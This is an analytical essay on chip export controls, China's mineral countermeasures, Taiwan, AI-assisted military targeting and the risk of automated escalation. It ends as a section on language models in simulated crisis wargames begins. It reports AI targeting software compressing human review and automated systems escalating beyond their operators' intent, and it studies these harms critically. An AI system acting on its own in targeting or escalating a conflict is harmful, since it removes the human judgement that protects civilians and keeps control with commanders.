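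For example, suppose a state values open trade at 10, the loss of its suppliers at −20, and war at −5. If it thinks trade will stay open with probability q, it values peace at 10q − 20(1 − q), or 30q − 20. Peace is then worth 7 at q = 0.9 but −8 at q = 0.4, which is worse than war even though trade is still flowing and nobody has attacked the state. War becomes preferable once q falls below 0.5.

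The standard example is Japan, which bought most of its oil from the United States until Washington cut off the supply in the summer of 1941. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor that December. But Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the embargo was partly a response to that, so the case doesn't show that trade restrictions cause wars between states otherwise at peace. Critics of the book accept that its historical evidence is rich but say ambiguities in its theory and method make firm conclusions difficult.

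Copeland also describes a "trade-security dilemma", which Hu Ran (2021) lists among the theory's key terms. A state that depends on foreign supplies builds up its forces to protect its access to them. Its suppliers find those forces threatening and sell it less, which confirms its fear of losing access. This resembles the loop between A and B, except that the first move is military.

### American chip controls since 2022

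On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted sales to China of advanced chips, of supercomputer parts and of the equipment for making chips. China was using such technology to produce weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to improve autonomous military systems, according to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). The rules also required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories. BIS would normally refuse to license equipment for Chinese-owned factories that made processors of the 14- or 16-nanometre generation or anything newer. (Smaller numbers mean more advanced chips.)

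The controls were meant to preserve a broader American lead in technology as well as to keep chips from China's military. Three weeks before the rules came out, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said that the United States should "maintain as large of a lead as possible" in key technologies. BIS repeated the phrase when it briefed the public on the rules, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2022). A lead in chips benefits the whole economy, so Chinese officials have some basis for calling the controls an attempt to hold their country down, though they exaggerate.

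Nvidia responded to the first rules by designing chips for China that exchanged data just slowly enough to stay within the limits. In October 2023 BIS replaced that speed test with one based on how much computing a chip does for its size. It also extended licensing requirements to 43 countries to catch resellers, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). Another package of rules followed on 2 December 2024, again aimed at China's ability to make chips for weapons and AI.

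President Trump then relaxed one part of this policy, announcing on 8 December 2025 that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation behind the company's best. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms from 15 January. Shipments of any such chip to China may not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment, and buyers must screen anyone who uses the chips remotely. Military users remain excluded. The administration argued that sales would increase Chinese reliance on American chips, while critics suspected that it was using the sales as leverage in trade talks.

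Very few chips arrived. In May the US government cleared ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, to buy H200s, but the Chinese authorities withheld their own approval to speed up domestic production, according to the South Korean newspaper Kyunghyang Shinmun's *엔비디아 H200 중국 출하 시작*. On 14 July Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that there had been "minimal exports of any H200s to China so far" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). China let in the first deliveries for ByteDance and Tencent in August, but most of each company's American allowance had to stay outside the mainland. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, put that allowance at up to 100,000 chips per company. By this stage China was doing much of the restricting itself. It had seen the United States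 cut off supplies twice, which gave it good reason not to rebuild its industry around American chips.

The Pentagon keeps a separate list of companies that it considers tied to the Chinese armed forces, as Congress ordered in the defence act for 2021. A listing damages a company's reputation and shuts it out of Pentagon contracts, but it doesn't by itself prohibit exports. The Pentagon added Tencent in January 2025, though the company objected that it was not a military supplier. Sixteen months later, another US agency cleared Tencent to buy H200 chips. The licence conditions rule out military use, which may explain the decision, but Chinese officials probably see the security case against Tencent as inconsistent.

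### The rule of 16 November 2026

Chinese companies could use American chips without owning them by renting time on chips in other countries. For years this was legal, because BIS had advised that a company selling computing power ships nothing to its customer. In January 2025 the chip analyst Dylan Patel told ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION* that ByteDance was a top customer of Oracle's and Google's clouds. He added that Malaysia had gained about three gigawatts of data centres in a few years, roughly what Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024, and that much of this capacity served Chinese firms.

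On 16 November 2026 BIS moved to close this route. Anyone supplying advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, now needs a licence if the centre will give a company headquartered in China more than a set amount of computing power. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", equivalent to about 750 H200s according to a TechCrunch calculation relayed by The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). This is far fewer than the tens of thousands of chips that companies use to train a leading model. The rule also covers chips already installed abroad if their owner starts renting them to Chinese customers, and operators already doing this have 90 days to get a licence. Exports of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil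 also need licences, unless the buyer is an American company that meets reporting conditions.

Both of Farrell and Newman's effects are present here. Data centres have to find out who owns their customers, and exporters have to keep records of those checks. BIS can learn a good deal from these records about who is renting what, and can then cut some of those customers off.

The BIS rule on remote access may not last in its current form. The law firm WilmerHale points out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had earlier asked Congress for a new law on remote access, apparently because it thought it lacked the power to act alone. An affected company could cite that request in a court challenge. BIS also described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, which is an unusual thing for an agency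 to say about its own regulation. The administration was divided, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had publicly complained about the Commerce Department's delays.

### Rare earths and other Chinese countermeasures

China's strongest chokepoint is mineral refining. China produces 99% of the world's primary low-purity gallium and about 80% of its natural graphite, according to US government estimates in The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). It also refines more than 90% of rare earths, a group of metals used in small quantities in magnets, lasers and electronics. Guided missiles and electric cars both need these magnets.

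The table lists the main Chinese measures beside the American steps that came before them. Its dates come from VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) and CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*.

| Date | American step | Chinese step |
|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Wider controls on chips and chipmaking equipment | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States |
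| April 2025 | Tariffs on imports from most countries | Export licences for seven rare earths |
| September and October 2025 | Export restrictions on subsidiaries of blacklisted companies | Much broader controls on rare earths |
| November 2025 | Pause in the subsidiary rule | One-year pause in the October controls and the 2024 ban |
| November 2026 | Licences for remote access to chips | Threat of countermeasures, and two more months of the pauses |

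China's October 2025 export controls would have applied even to products that foreign companies made abroad with Chinese rare earths, according to *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026) in the newsletter Global Rift. The United States had long used the same technique on chips. The threat to American industry helped push Washington into the truce that Trump and Xi agreed in South Korea that autumn, and both governments learned that controlling a chokepoint could win concessions. Trump has since promoted deals with India, Australia and Japan to reduce dependence on "any single foreign supplier" of minerals, so the United States is now building its own supply while China builds its own chips.

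Two restrictions stayed in force throughout the truce. Exporters still need a licence for the seven rare earths that China restricted in April 2025, including dysprosium and terbium, which are important for high-performance magnets. China also still bans exports of dual-use minerals to American military users or for military purposes, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund told VOA. An American phone maker can therefore buy Chinese gallium, while a radar maker officially cannot. This ban is the most direct link between the trade conflict and weapons production, and the two leaders' friendlier meetings have not ended it.

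The last row of the table fits the loop less neatly, because leaders can evidently interrupt the exchange when they want something else more. China's Commerce Ministry threatened retaliation on 17 November, and Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) quoted a Foreign Ministry spokesman who accused Washington of "unjustifiably suppressing" Chinese high-tech industries. A week later, China still extended its pause on the minerals ban. Trump had also postponed even tougher chip limits before the summit, saying "I don't think you want to insult China just before you get there".

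In Copeland's terms, though, a pause helps only if it changes what each side expects, and a two-month pause does little for a manufacturer deciding whether to build a refinery. The trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027 and the pause on the minerals ban on 27 January. On 25 November the United States announced plans for a new 20% tariff on China. William Yang of the International Crisis Group told CNA that he expects more retaliation after the new Congress meets in January. The MATCH Act, a bill before Congress that would restrict sales of chipmaking equipment, could also trigger retaliation. Chim Lee of the Economist Intelligence Unit thinks that China would treat it as "a pretty big red line".

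### Slower chips, and perhaps harder aims

There is fairly good evidence that the controls have held back Chinese chipmaking, weaker evidence that they have held back Chinese AI, and hardly any that they have held back Chinese AI weapons.

Bessent said on 20 November that China was "probably many years behind" in chips, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He was defending his own government's policy, but China's efforts to rent American chips abroad also suggest that it is behind. Chinese firms dispute the size of the gap. One start-up claimed in July to be ready to mass-produce a 14-nanometre chip, the DF1000, that matches the H200. This is the company's claim about its own product, but if true, it means that clever design can make up for a good deal of outdated manufacturing.

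The American lead in AI models is much smaller than its lead in hardware, which is measured in years. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated in January 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. The estimate is based on public benchmark scores and is now most of a year old. Chinese companies have kept up partly by renting and stockpiling foreign chips and partly by getting more out of the ones they have.

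This doesn't show that the controls failed, because nobody can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. A steady gap of seven months is consistent both with controls that stopped China from catching up and with controls that made no difference. The new limit on remote access should provide a better test. If Chinese firms depended on rented chips, their models should fall further behind in 2027, unless the firms find another workaround or the rule collapses.

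The effect on weapons is probably even smaller. The image-recognition program that guides a drone in its last seconds of flight runs on a small, cheap chip, and an army can train it on far fewer processors than a chatbot needs. Controls on data-centre chips matter more for large models that plan operations or search for software flaws, but even for these, an army would need only a small share of the computing power that the country's civilian companies already have.

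The controls have clearly hardened Chinese industrial policy, as Beijing showed when it held up purchases of a better American chip to protect domestic ones. Their effect on China's military aims is less clear. They can't have created its ambition to use AI in war, because its doctrine of "intelligentized" warfare dates from 2019 at the latest, three years before the first chip rules, and American officials cited China's existing military programmes as their reason for acting. But the controls may have strengthened the case of those in Beijing who say that conflict with the United States is coming regardless.

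A less speculative drawback is that if the Chinese army runs on Chinese chips, Washington can no longer threaten to cut off its supply in a crisis. The H200 policy made some sense for this reason, since China would have something to lose if it depended on American chips. But by the time the policy came, China no longer wanted to depend on them.

### Taiwan's factories

Nvidia designs its chips but outsources their manufacture, mostly to the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC). By common estimates, TSMC's plants in Taiwan produce about nine in ten of the world's most advanced processors. China claims the island as its territory, a claim Taiwan's government rejects. The United States and China therefore both have a large stake in a few factories roughly a hundred miles from the Chinese coast.

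The journalist Craig Addison's *Silicon Shield* (2001) popularised the hopeful view that Taiwan's chip factories help protect it from invasion. An invasion would wreck or idle the factories, so China would lose chips that its own industries need. The United States would lose chips too, which gives it a strong reason to help defend the island.

Sceptics reply that Taiwan's chip industry protects it less than it used to, partly because of American policy. Export controls already stop TSMC from making the most advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, so China would lose less if the factories were destroyed. The United States might even suffer more than China, which a Chinese planner could count as an advantage. TSMC's new plants in Arizona will also gradually weaken the economic reason for Americans to fight for Taiwan.

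Capturing Taiwan's chip factories is a less convincing motive for a Chinese invasion. The factories depend on Dutch machines, Japanese chemicals, American software and engineers who may have fled, so China probably couldn't run them. The more serious worry is that China would invade for political reasons and that the factories would no longer be enough to deter it.

The earlier calculation helps explain why analysts disagree. In it, a dependent state valued open trade at 10, a cut-off at −20 and war at −5. If the state builds its own supply, it might value open trade at only 4 and a cut-off at −2. The value of war would also rise to −1, because an embargo would hurt less. If the state also wants a disputed territory for its own sake, the value of war rises by a further 4. The table shows how confident the state must be that trade will stay open before it prefers peace.

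| | No territorial aim | Territorial aim worth 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Dependent on imports | 50% | 63% |
| Largely self-sufficient | 17% | 83% |

Self-sufficiency makes a state much more peaceful if it would fight only for access to supplies, but more dangerous if it wants the supplier's territory anyway. People who think Beijing mainly fears economic strangulation can therefore welcome a self-sufficient China, while those who think it wants Taiwan for reasons of history and national pride should be worried. The second group has the better case on motives, since China's claim to the island is decades older than TSMC. That doesn't mean war is likely, because dependence on foreign chips is only one of the things that hold China back. An invasion across the sea could also fail or bring in a nuclear-armed opponent.

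### AI safeguards at trade summits

Trump and Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen, with both trade and AI on the agenda. The first two meetings produced a plan to cut tariffs on $30 billion of trade, a truce until 10 January and an agreement to communicate better about AI risks, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. Bessent said the leaders also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions. The Commerce Department had issued its rule on remote access three days before that meeting.

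Bargaining over trade and AI together has some advantages. The two presidents probably would not have met three times in seven months to discuss AI safety alone. They met to discuss tariffs and soybeans, and officials could add AI to the agenda. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group suggested that easy trade deals may also build some trust. Bessent went further and said that competition over AI had "nothing to do with" the understanding on human involvement.

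Trade disputes can also make it harder for the United States and China to discuss AI safety. Their officials were due to hold a first AI dialogue soon after the new US chip restrictions, and The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* reported that the dispute might affect it. Guo Shan, an economist at Hutong Research, told CNA that the chance of safety talks had probably narrowed since a scandal over Nvidia chips allegedly diverted to China. She said the Chinese see an internal fight in Washington and "don't really know who they can talk to". A trade truce that comes up for renewal every two months also makes the goodwill that an AI channel depends on less certain.

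Linking security controls to trade negotiations also makes each side's security claims harder to believe. The United States banned H200 sales to China and then licensed them during a trade negotiation, and it is hard to explain both decisions on security grounds. China's minerals controls raise the same suspicion. Once officials have traded a security measure for soybean purchases, their counterparts will reasonably assume that the next one is also negotiable.

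A hotline for AI accidents is useful to both countries whatever the tariff rate. Washington and Moscow kept their hotline even when Cold War tensions were high. The two governments would do better to use trade summits to start such arrangements, then have a separate group of officials run them on a timetable that continues after the trade truce ends. Neither government could then threaten to walk out of the safety talks to get a better deal on chips, and both may be reluctant to give up that leverage.

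## AI in targeting and the shrinking time for human judgement

Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, if Bessent's account is right. But a person can be involved in choosing a target and still have little influence. Their influence depends largely on how much time they have and whether they can check the computer's answer against other information.

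This became a pressing matter on 28 February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. With help from the Maven Smart System, US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. That was ten times what they could have managed before Maven, according to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*

### One target's path through Maven

To target a mobile missile launcher beside a warehouse, a military first collects sensor data. Satellites photograph the area, a drone films it and a listening post picks up a radio signal. In 2024 Maven drew on 179 data sources at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. No staff could look through all of this by eye. A Maxar executive told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of the company's satellite images. Errors can arise even at this stage, because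 a picture may be out of date or what looks like a launcher may be an inflatable decoy.

The second step is detection, in which an image-recognition program draws a yellow box around the launcher. These programs can find launchers, towed guns, radars and ships, and the whole staff sees the results in Maven in real time, according to the Field Artillery Association's *XVIII Airborne Corps BAS-T Employment*. A program can miss the launcher or mistake a fuel lorry for one, especially in conditions unlike those in its training pictures. In early tests, Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Probasco (2024) reports in *Building the Tech Coalition* that soldiers also noticed it became less accurate when the weather changed, and that its developers then improved it. Maven is probably much better now.

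Maven then fuses the detection with other information, including the positions of friendly forces and civilians, on a single map. This used to be slow. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said analysts once spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. But fusion can attach an old record to a new picture, for example by labelling the warehouse as a barracks because it was one ten years ago. It can also make one report look like two if the report arrives through two databases.

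An analyst checks the label and nominates the launcher as a target. Maven then ranks the aircraft and missiles that could hit it by criteria such as distance, fuel and time to strike. A language model, so far Anthropic's Claude, lets staff ask questions in plain English and can search thousands of detections for patterns. An anonymous official told the journalist Katrina Manson that language models make targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition. But the model's summaries can read well and still omit doubts that an analyst expressed earlier.

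The request then goes up the chain of command to an approver, who has to decide whether the target is lawful and worth a missile but may see only a tidy file and not the blurred image behind it. After someone orders the strike, the launcher may still drive away or a bus may stop beside it. After the strike, analysts study new images to assess the damage and store the result in Maven. If they check only whether the missile destroyed the object in the yellow box, they can record a wrecked fuel lorry as a success without anyone learning that the label was wrong.

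The Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said that staff previously had to move detections by hand between eight or nine systems. This wasted time and led to copying mistakes, but it also gave more people a chance to notice something odd.

### From six minutes to 36 seconds

Suppose analysts nominate 1,000 targets a day and ten officers approve them, working ten hours each. The officers have 6,000 minutes in total, so each target gets six minutes. In that time an officer can look at a recent picture and ask a question, but may not get an answer. If better software produces ten times as many nominations for the same ten officers, each target gets 36 seconds.

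The US Army's ambitions are closer to the second case. In exercises, about 20 people using Maven performed as well as a targeting cell of more than 2,000 people from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Probasco writes that army leaders hope to reach 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to reject a target. At that rate, 20 people who did nothing but decide would each have 72 seconds per decision.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a more extreme comparison, quoted in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. He said that 50 to 100 people spent six months planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion, while in the Iran war one person did the equivalent work for about 2,000 targets in two weeks. By his figures, assuming ten-hour days, the work per target fell from at least 90 hours to about four minutes. Palantir sells the software, and Sankar was probably not counting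 the final approval, so his figures are best treated as a sales claim.

Averages like these can also make the problem look worse than it is. Many of the targets on the first day in Iran were probably fixed sites that planners had studied long before. After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to CSIS figures in Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). At that rate, ten approvers could spend 12 to 20 minutes on each target. The actual number of approvers and the time they took are not public.

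### Why an accurate classifier can be mostly wrong

Time for review matters because even a good classifier, a program that sorts objects into categories, can raise mostly false alarms. Suppose it examines 10,000 objects, 100 of them military, and is right 95% of the time on both military and civilian objects. It flags 95 of the military objects, but also 495 of the 9,900 civilian ones. Only 95 of its 590 alarms, or about 16%, are therefore correct.

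The table shows how this share changes under other assumptions.

| Assumptions for 10,000 objects | Military objects flagged | Civilian objects flagged | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% military, classifier 95% right | 95 | 495 | 16% |
| 1% military, classifier 99% right | 99 | 99 | 50% |
| 20% military, classifier 95% right | 1,900 | 400 | 83% |
| 1% military, two independent checks, each 95% right | 90 | 25 | 78% |

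The same program can therefore work well over a tank column but badly over a city. Its accuracy on an exercise range full of military vehicles is a poor guide to how many of its alarms will be false where nearly everything is civilian.

A second check helps a great deal, but only if it is independent. A reviewer who looks at the same blurred image or trusts the same outdated database will tend to repeat the first mistake. The quality of the review matters just as much. In the first case, a reviewer who passes all 95 real targets and one in ten false alarms will approve about 145 objects, a third of them civilian. If haste makes the reviewer pass half of the false alarms, 72% of the approved objects will be civilian.

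### Automation bias

Reviewers may miss the machine's mistakes partly because of what psychologists call automation bias, a tendency to rely on a machine more than its accuracy justifies. People may follow its wrong advice or fail to act because it gave no warning. In 2003, American Patriot missile batteries killed three allied airmen in two accidents after their automated systems misidentified friendly aircraft. The crews' established practice was to leave the automated settings on.

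People also make the opposite mistake, known as algorithm aversion, and reject good advice because it comes from a machine. In 1988 the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. The ship's computer had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew rejected this under extreme stress, write Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) in *What is Human in Judgment?*

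*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on these biases in a military task. The participants were 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. They learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by features such as tail shape, and practised five times with feedback. They then judged ten partly hidden aircraft, with either seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the adviser was described as having "undergone extensive testing and training" or as still being tested.

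People changed their answer 23% of the time when they received advice. The estimated chance of switching after advice from the AI was 19% for people with the least familiarity with AI, 29% for those in the middle and 22% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge gives people confidence in AI before they learn its limits.

But switching isn't always a mistake. The participants got only 2.65 of the five practice rounds right on average, barely better than chance, so many of them had good reason to take advice. The curve is therefore better evidence of who follows a machine's advice than of who follows it too much. The participants also weren't soldiers, and nobody would die if they were wrong.

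Kahn and colleagues dealt with the first of these limits by giving the same test to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, in May 2025, and comparing the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The cadets changed their answers a little over half as often as the public, whether measured by the rates in the paper's summary tables (14% against 23%) or those in its text (6.5% against 11.6%). The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to follow a well-tested adviser as one still in testing (8.5% against 4.6%), while the young members of the public hardly distinguished between the two. In the easier rounds, where a careful look was enough to find the right answer, the public followed wrong advice from the AI in 9% of trials.

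The researchers suggest that military education helps, which is plausible. But the cadets were also much better at the task, with 77% correct in practice against 52% for the public, and people who know the answer need less advice. The two surveys were also three years apart. The cadets made only ten judgements, for a small amount of course credit, which is very different from reviewing hundreds of nominations during a night shift.

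A review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which Kahn and colleagues cite, reported that people make more of these errors with automation that is always highly accurate than with automation whose accuracy varies. If Maven is right 99 times in a row, its users have little reason to look hard at the hundredth target. As the software improves, it may therefore make fewer errors overall while its users miss a larger share of those that remain.

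### Ukraine and Gaza

Ukrainian forces use the programs Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine data from battlefield sensors and recommend actions. This is well established because the Ukrainian defence ministry describes such software. The evidence for autonomous weapons is weaker. The Indian Express reported that cheap racing drones became deadlier than artillery and that some gained autonomous functions. Those functions may only steer a drone to a target its pilot chose. There are no reliable public figures on how often a drone on either side has picked its own target.

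In Gaza, Israeli forces used two decision-support systems, Gospel and Lavender, to generate targeting recommendations and search databases of suspected fighters. Accounts differ on how carefully people checked the results. Anonymous Israeli officers told +972 Magazine in 2024 that they had spent about 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked. The Israeli military replied that Lavender was only a database for cross-checking intelligence. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting, conclude that the 20-second figure was probably wrong and that the important factor was how much uncertainty commanders had agreed to accept.

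This correction suggests that people had more control over Lavender than it had seemed, but it doesn't show that the strikes were careful, because a commander who reads the file and accepts weak evidence can kill as many civilians as one who never reads it.

Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* repeats another allegation, that Lavender had a "10% false positive rate", without giving a source. The phrase is ambiguous. If it means that one in ten people on the list was not a fighter, a list of 1,000 names would contain 100 mistakes. If it means that the system flagged one in ten of the civilians it examined, most of the list would probably be wrong, for the same reason as in the calculation above.

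### The war with Iran

American forces used Maven on a large scale in the Iran war. A Central Command spokesman confirmed that AI "helps soldiers make smarter decisions faster", according to NDTV's *'Let AI Do It'*, although humans still made the decisions to fire. The number of targets is less certain. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, gives 13,000 after one month, while Democracy Now! gave the administration's figure as 11,000 on the 32nd day. Claude's role is known only from press reports. Money.bg's *Изкуственият интелект на Anthropic е насочил ударите по над 6000 цели*, a Bulgarian summary of American newspaper investigations, reports that Claude recommended targets, supplied coordinates and ranked priorities. Hours before the bombing began, Trump had ordered agencies to stop using Anthropic's products because the company would not drop its limits on mass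 surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The military kept using Claude because it was hard to remove in the middle of a war.

The worst known error of the war was a missile strike on a primary school in Minab, southern Iran, that killed more than 165 people, most of them girls aged 7 to 12. A preliminary Pentagon inquiry found that the missile was probably an American Tomahawk. Money.bg reports that, according to people familiar with the findings, the coordinates came from outdated Defense Intelligence Agency records. The school had been separate from the neighbouring military site since about 2017, and satellite images showed the bright murals on its walls.

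It is not yet clear whether AI contributed. Democracy Now! reported that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven played a part. A Ukrainian drone developer quoted in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) thought the strike exposed a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but the preliminary findings don't establish that. Officers made mistakes with old maps long before AI. In 1999, American bombers hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after planners mislocated a Yugoslav arms agency, and their databases still listed the embassy at its old site.

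The Minab findings are consistent with the danger of an old record passing through a fast process without an independent check. A person with a recent satellite image and a few minutes might well have noticed the school. An image-recognition program might well have noticed it too, if it had been set to look for playgrounds as well as launchers.

Faster targeting has also not won the war. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region and the few tankers that entered the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". They can use Maven to help find the next thousand targets, but not to determine whether hitting them will make Iran's government give in.

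### How two automated forces could escalate

So far, only one side in these wars has had to worry about the speed of its own software. If two rivals automate their responses, each system will react to the other, and a conflict could grow beyond what either government intended. Researchers call this inadvertent escalation, and some call the extreme case a "flash war", after the stock-market "flash crash" of 6 May 2010.

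That afternoon an investment firm's program began selling $4.1 billion of contracts tied to American share prices. It sold faster as trading volume rose, whatever the price. High-speed trading programs bought the contracts and quickly sold them to one another, which raised the volume and made the first program sell faster. Share indices fell by 5 to 6% within minutes, although every program had followed its instructions and nobody had wanted a crash. The exchange then automatically stopped trading in the contract for five seconds, and most prices soon recovered.

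Suppose state A's drones patrol a strait near state B. B's air defences automatically aim a radar at any drone within 20 kilometres. A's drones treat this as a sign that a missile is coming and jam the radar. B's software treats jamming as the start of an attack and fires, and A's next group of drones is authorised to strike any launcher that has fired. Each rule probably seemed defensive to the officers who approved it. By the time they can ask what happened, A's drones have hit B's launchers and both sides have evidence that the other attacked.

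This kind of exchange escalates only if each reply is larger than the last, however fast the replies come, as with arms spending in Jervis's dollar test. If each reply is 1.2 times as strong as the one before, the tenth is about six times as strong as the first blow. Ten replies take ten hours if people need an hour to approve each one, which leaves time for a call between capitals, but less than two minutes if software replies in ten seconds. The danger arises when the rule for replying escalates and the pace leaves no time for anyone to change it. If each reply is smaller than the last, automation only makes the exchange fade out faster.

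Kempkey and colleagues argue that the Cold War's proxy conflicts never led to a direct war between the superpowers partly because decisions took several hours. Garcia (2026), in *Global Catastrophic Risks 2026*, fears that leaders in a faster crisis would feel compelled to authorise a response before they understood the situation.

The best-known test is a wargame that the research institute RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). Human players commanded forces that included autonomous systems, and the speed of these systems led to inadvertent escalation. Players also changed the autonomy settings to signal resolve, much as a driver in a game of chicken might throw away the steering wheel to show that he can no longer swerve. That threat works only if the other driver sees it. A rival cannot see a software setting, so it may take the signal for a bluff or miss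 it entirely.

RAND also warned that machines would probably be worse than people at interpreting signals, especially attempts to calm things down. A captain may understand that a ship turning away slowly wants to stop the confrontation, while a program that tracks distance and speed may miss this. But a wargame's results depend on its designers' assumptions about how the weapons behave, and RAND called its report exploratory. The report shows that this kind of escalation is plausible, but not how likely it is.

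In some respects, the comparison with the stock market overstates the risk of a flash war. Trading programs had permission to trade all day, whereas most weapons still need a person's permission to fire. Drones also take time to reach their targets and run out of ammunition, so a war at sea can't develop as fast as prices can fall. Cyberattacks are the main exception. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* adds that most research on the subject focuses on such risks and pays less attention to how AI might help a state bargain.

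In other respects the comparison understates the danger. No authority can pause two armies the way the exchange could pause all trading for five seconds. Exchanges also cancelled the most absurd trades of that afternoon, but nobody can undo the sinking of a destroyer. Share prices recovered because buyers saw a bargain, and soldiers under fire have no similar reason to stop fighting.

### Can AI make targeting safer?

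Defenders of AI in targeting can fairly reply that the human process was never very good. Probasco describes targeting without Maven as manual, inefficient and prone to errors from the first data to the final permission. Tired people misread coordinates, and frightened crews misjudge what they see, as happened on the Vincennes. Software can search for schools and hospitals near a target as easily as it searches for launchers, and it doesn't become angry after an attack. If it finishes in seconds what once took hours, commanders could use the time saved to check for risks to civilians.

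The evidence that this happens is weak. CSIS claims that Maven can speed up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but cites no figures on civilian deaths or wrongly chosen targets. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) examined early American experiments with the technology in Somalia and found no evidence that it reduced harm. Civilian harm increased after its introduction. The software may not be to blame, since the first Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, the year Project Maven began, but the claim that it protects civilians better remains unproven. In the case of Iran, a former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that the administration had cut the staff responsible for preventing civilian casualties, so time saved by software may not have gone into more careful checks.

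The reply is more convincing about commanders' own interests. Officers don't want a weapon that hits friendly troops, wastes scarce missiles on lorries or starts a larger war without orders. They will have to answer for it if one does. Officers who use Maven have also been willing to criticise it. Brigadier General John Cogbill, then deputy commander of the 18th Airborne Corps, gave the system a "C", according to AFCEA's *18th Airborne Corps’ 'Tricky' AI Journey*. A professional army is therefore unlikely to simply hand control of its weapons to a program.

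However, a commander who fears losing to a faster enemy has an equally strong reason to give up some control, and can do so without deciding to. This happens if target nominations grow from 1,000 a day to 10,000 while the number of approvers stays at ten. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* argues that analysts must know when to question the machine, but an approver with 36 seconds per target has little time to use that knowledge. Armed forces could set a minimum review time for each kind of target and stop accepting nominations when approvers have no time for more. They could also add known false targets to the queue, as airports do with pictures of fake weapons to test baggage screeners, and count how many are approved. These measures would slow the campaign somewhat, but commanders would learn whether their approvers are really checking.

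## Language models as advisers in simulated crises

An officer using Maven decides about one target at a time, but a military staff can ask a language model broader questions, such as how their government should respond to a blockade. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, give the example of an American officer in Europe who gives a model reports of Russian troop movements and asks for ways to deter an attack. Governments publish very little about the results of such advice, so researchers put models into simulated crises and record their choices.

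### How a simulated crisis works

*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes a game that later researchers have copied. The researchers wrote short histories and aims for eight invented nations and had the same language model play all eight. On each of 14 simulated days, every nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade talks to a nuclear strike. A second model then summarised the consequences, and the summary went into the next day's instructions. Some games started from a neutral situation and others after an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers ran each combination of model and starting point ten times because a model can give different answers to the same question.

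The researchers turned the actions in each game into an escalation score so that they could compare games. For example, if a nation called Green found a rival's warships off its coast, its model might respond with a paragraph of reasoning and three actions, and those actions would count toward the score.

| Green's action | Class of action | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Propose peace talks | De-escalation | −2 |
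| Hold a naval exercise | Posturing | 4 |
| Impose sanctions | Non-violent escalation | 12 |
| Total for the day | | 14 |

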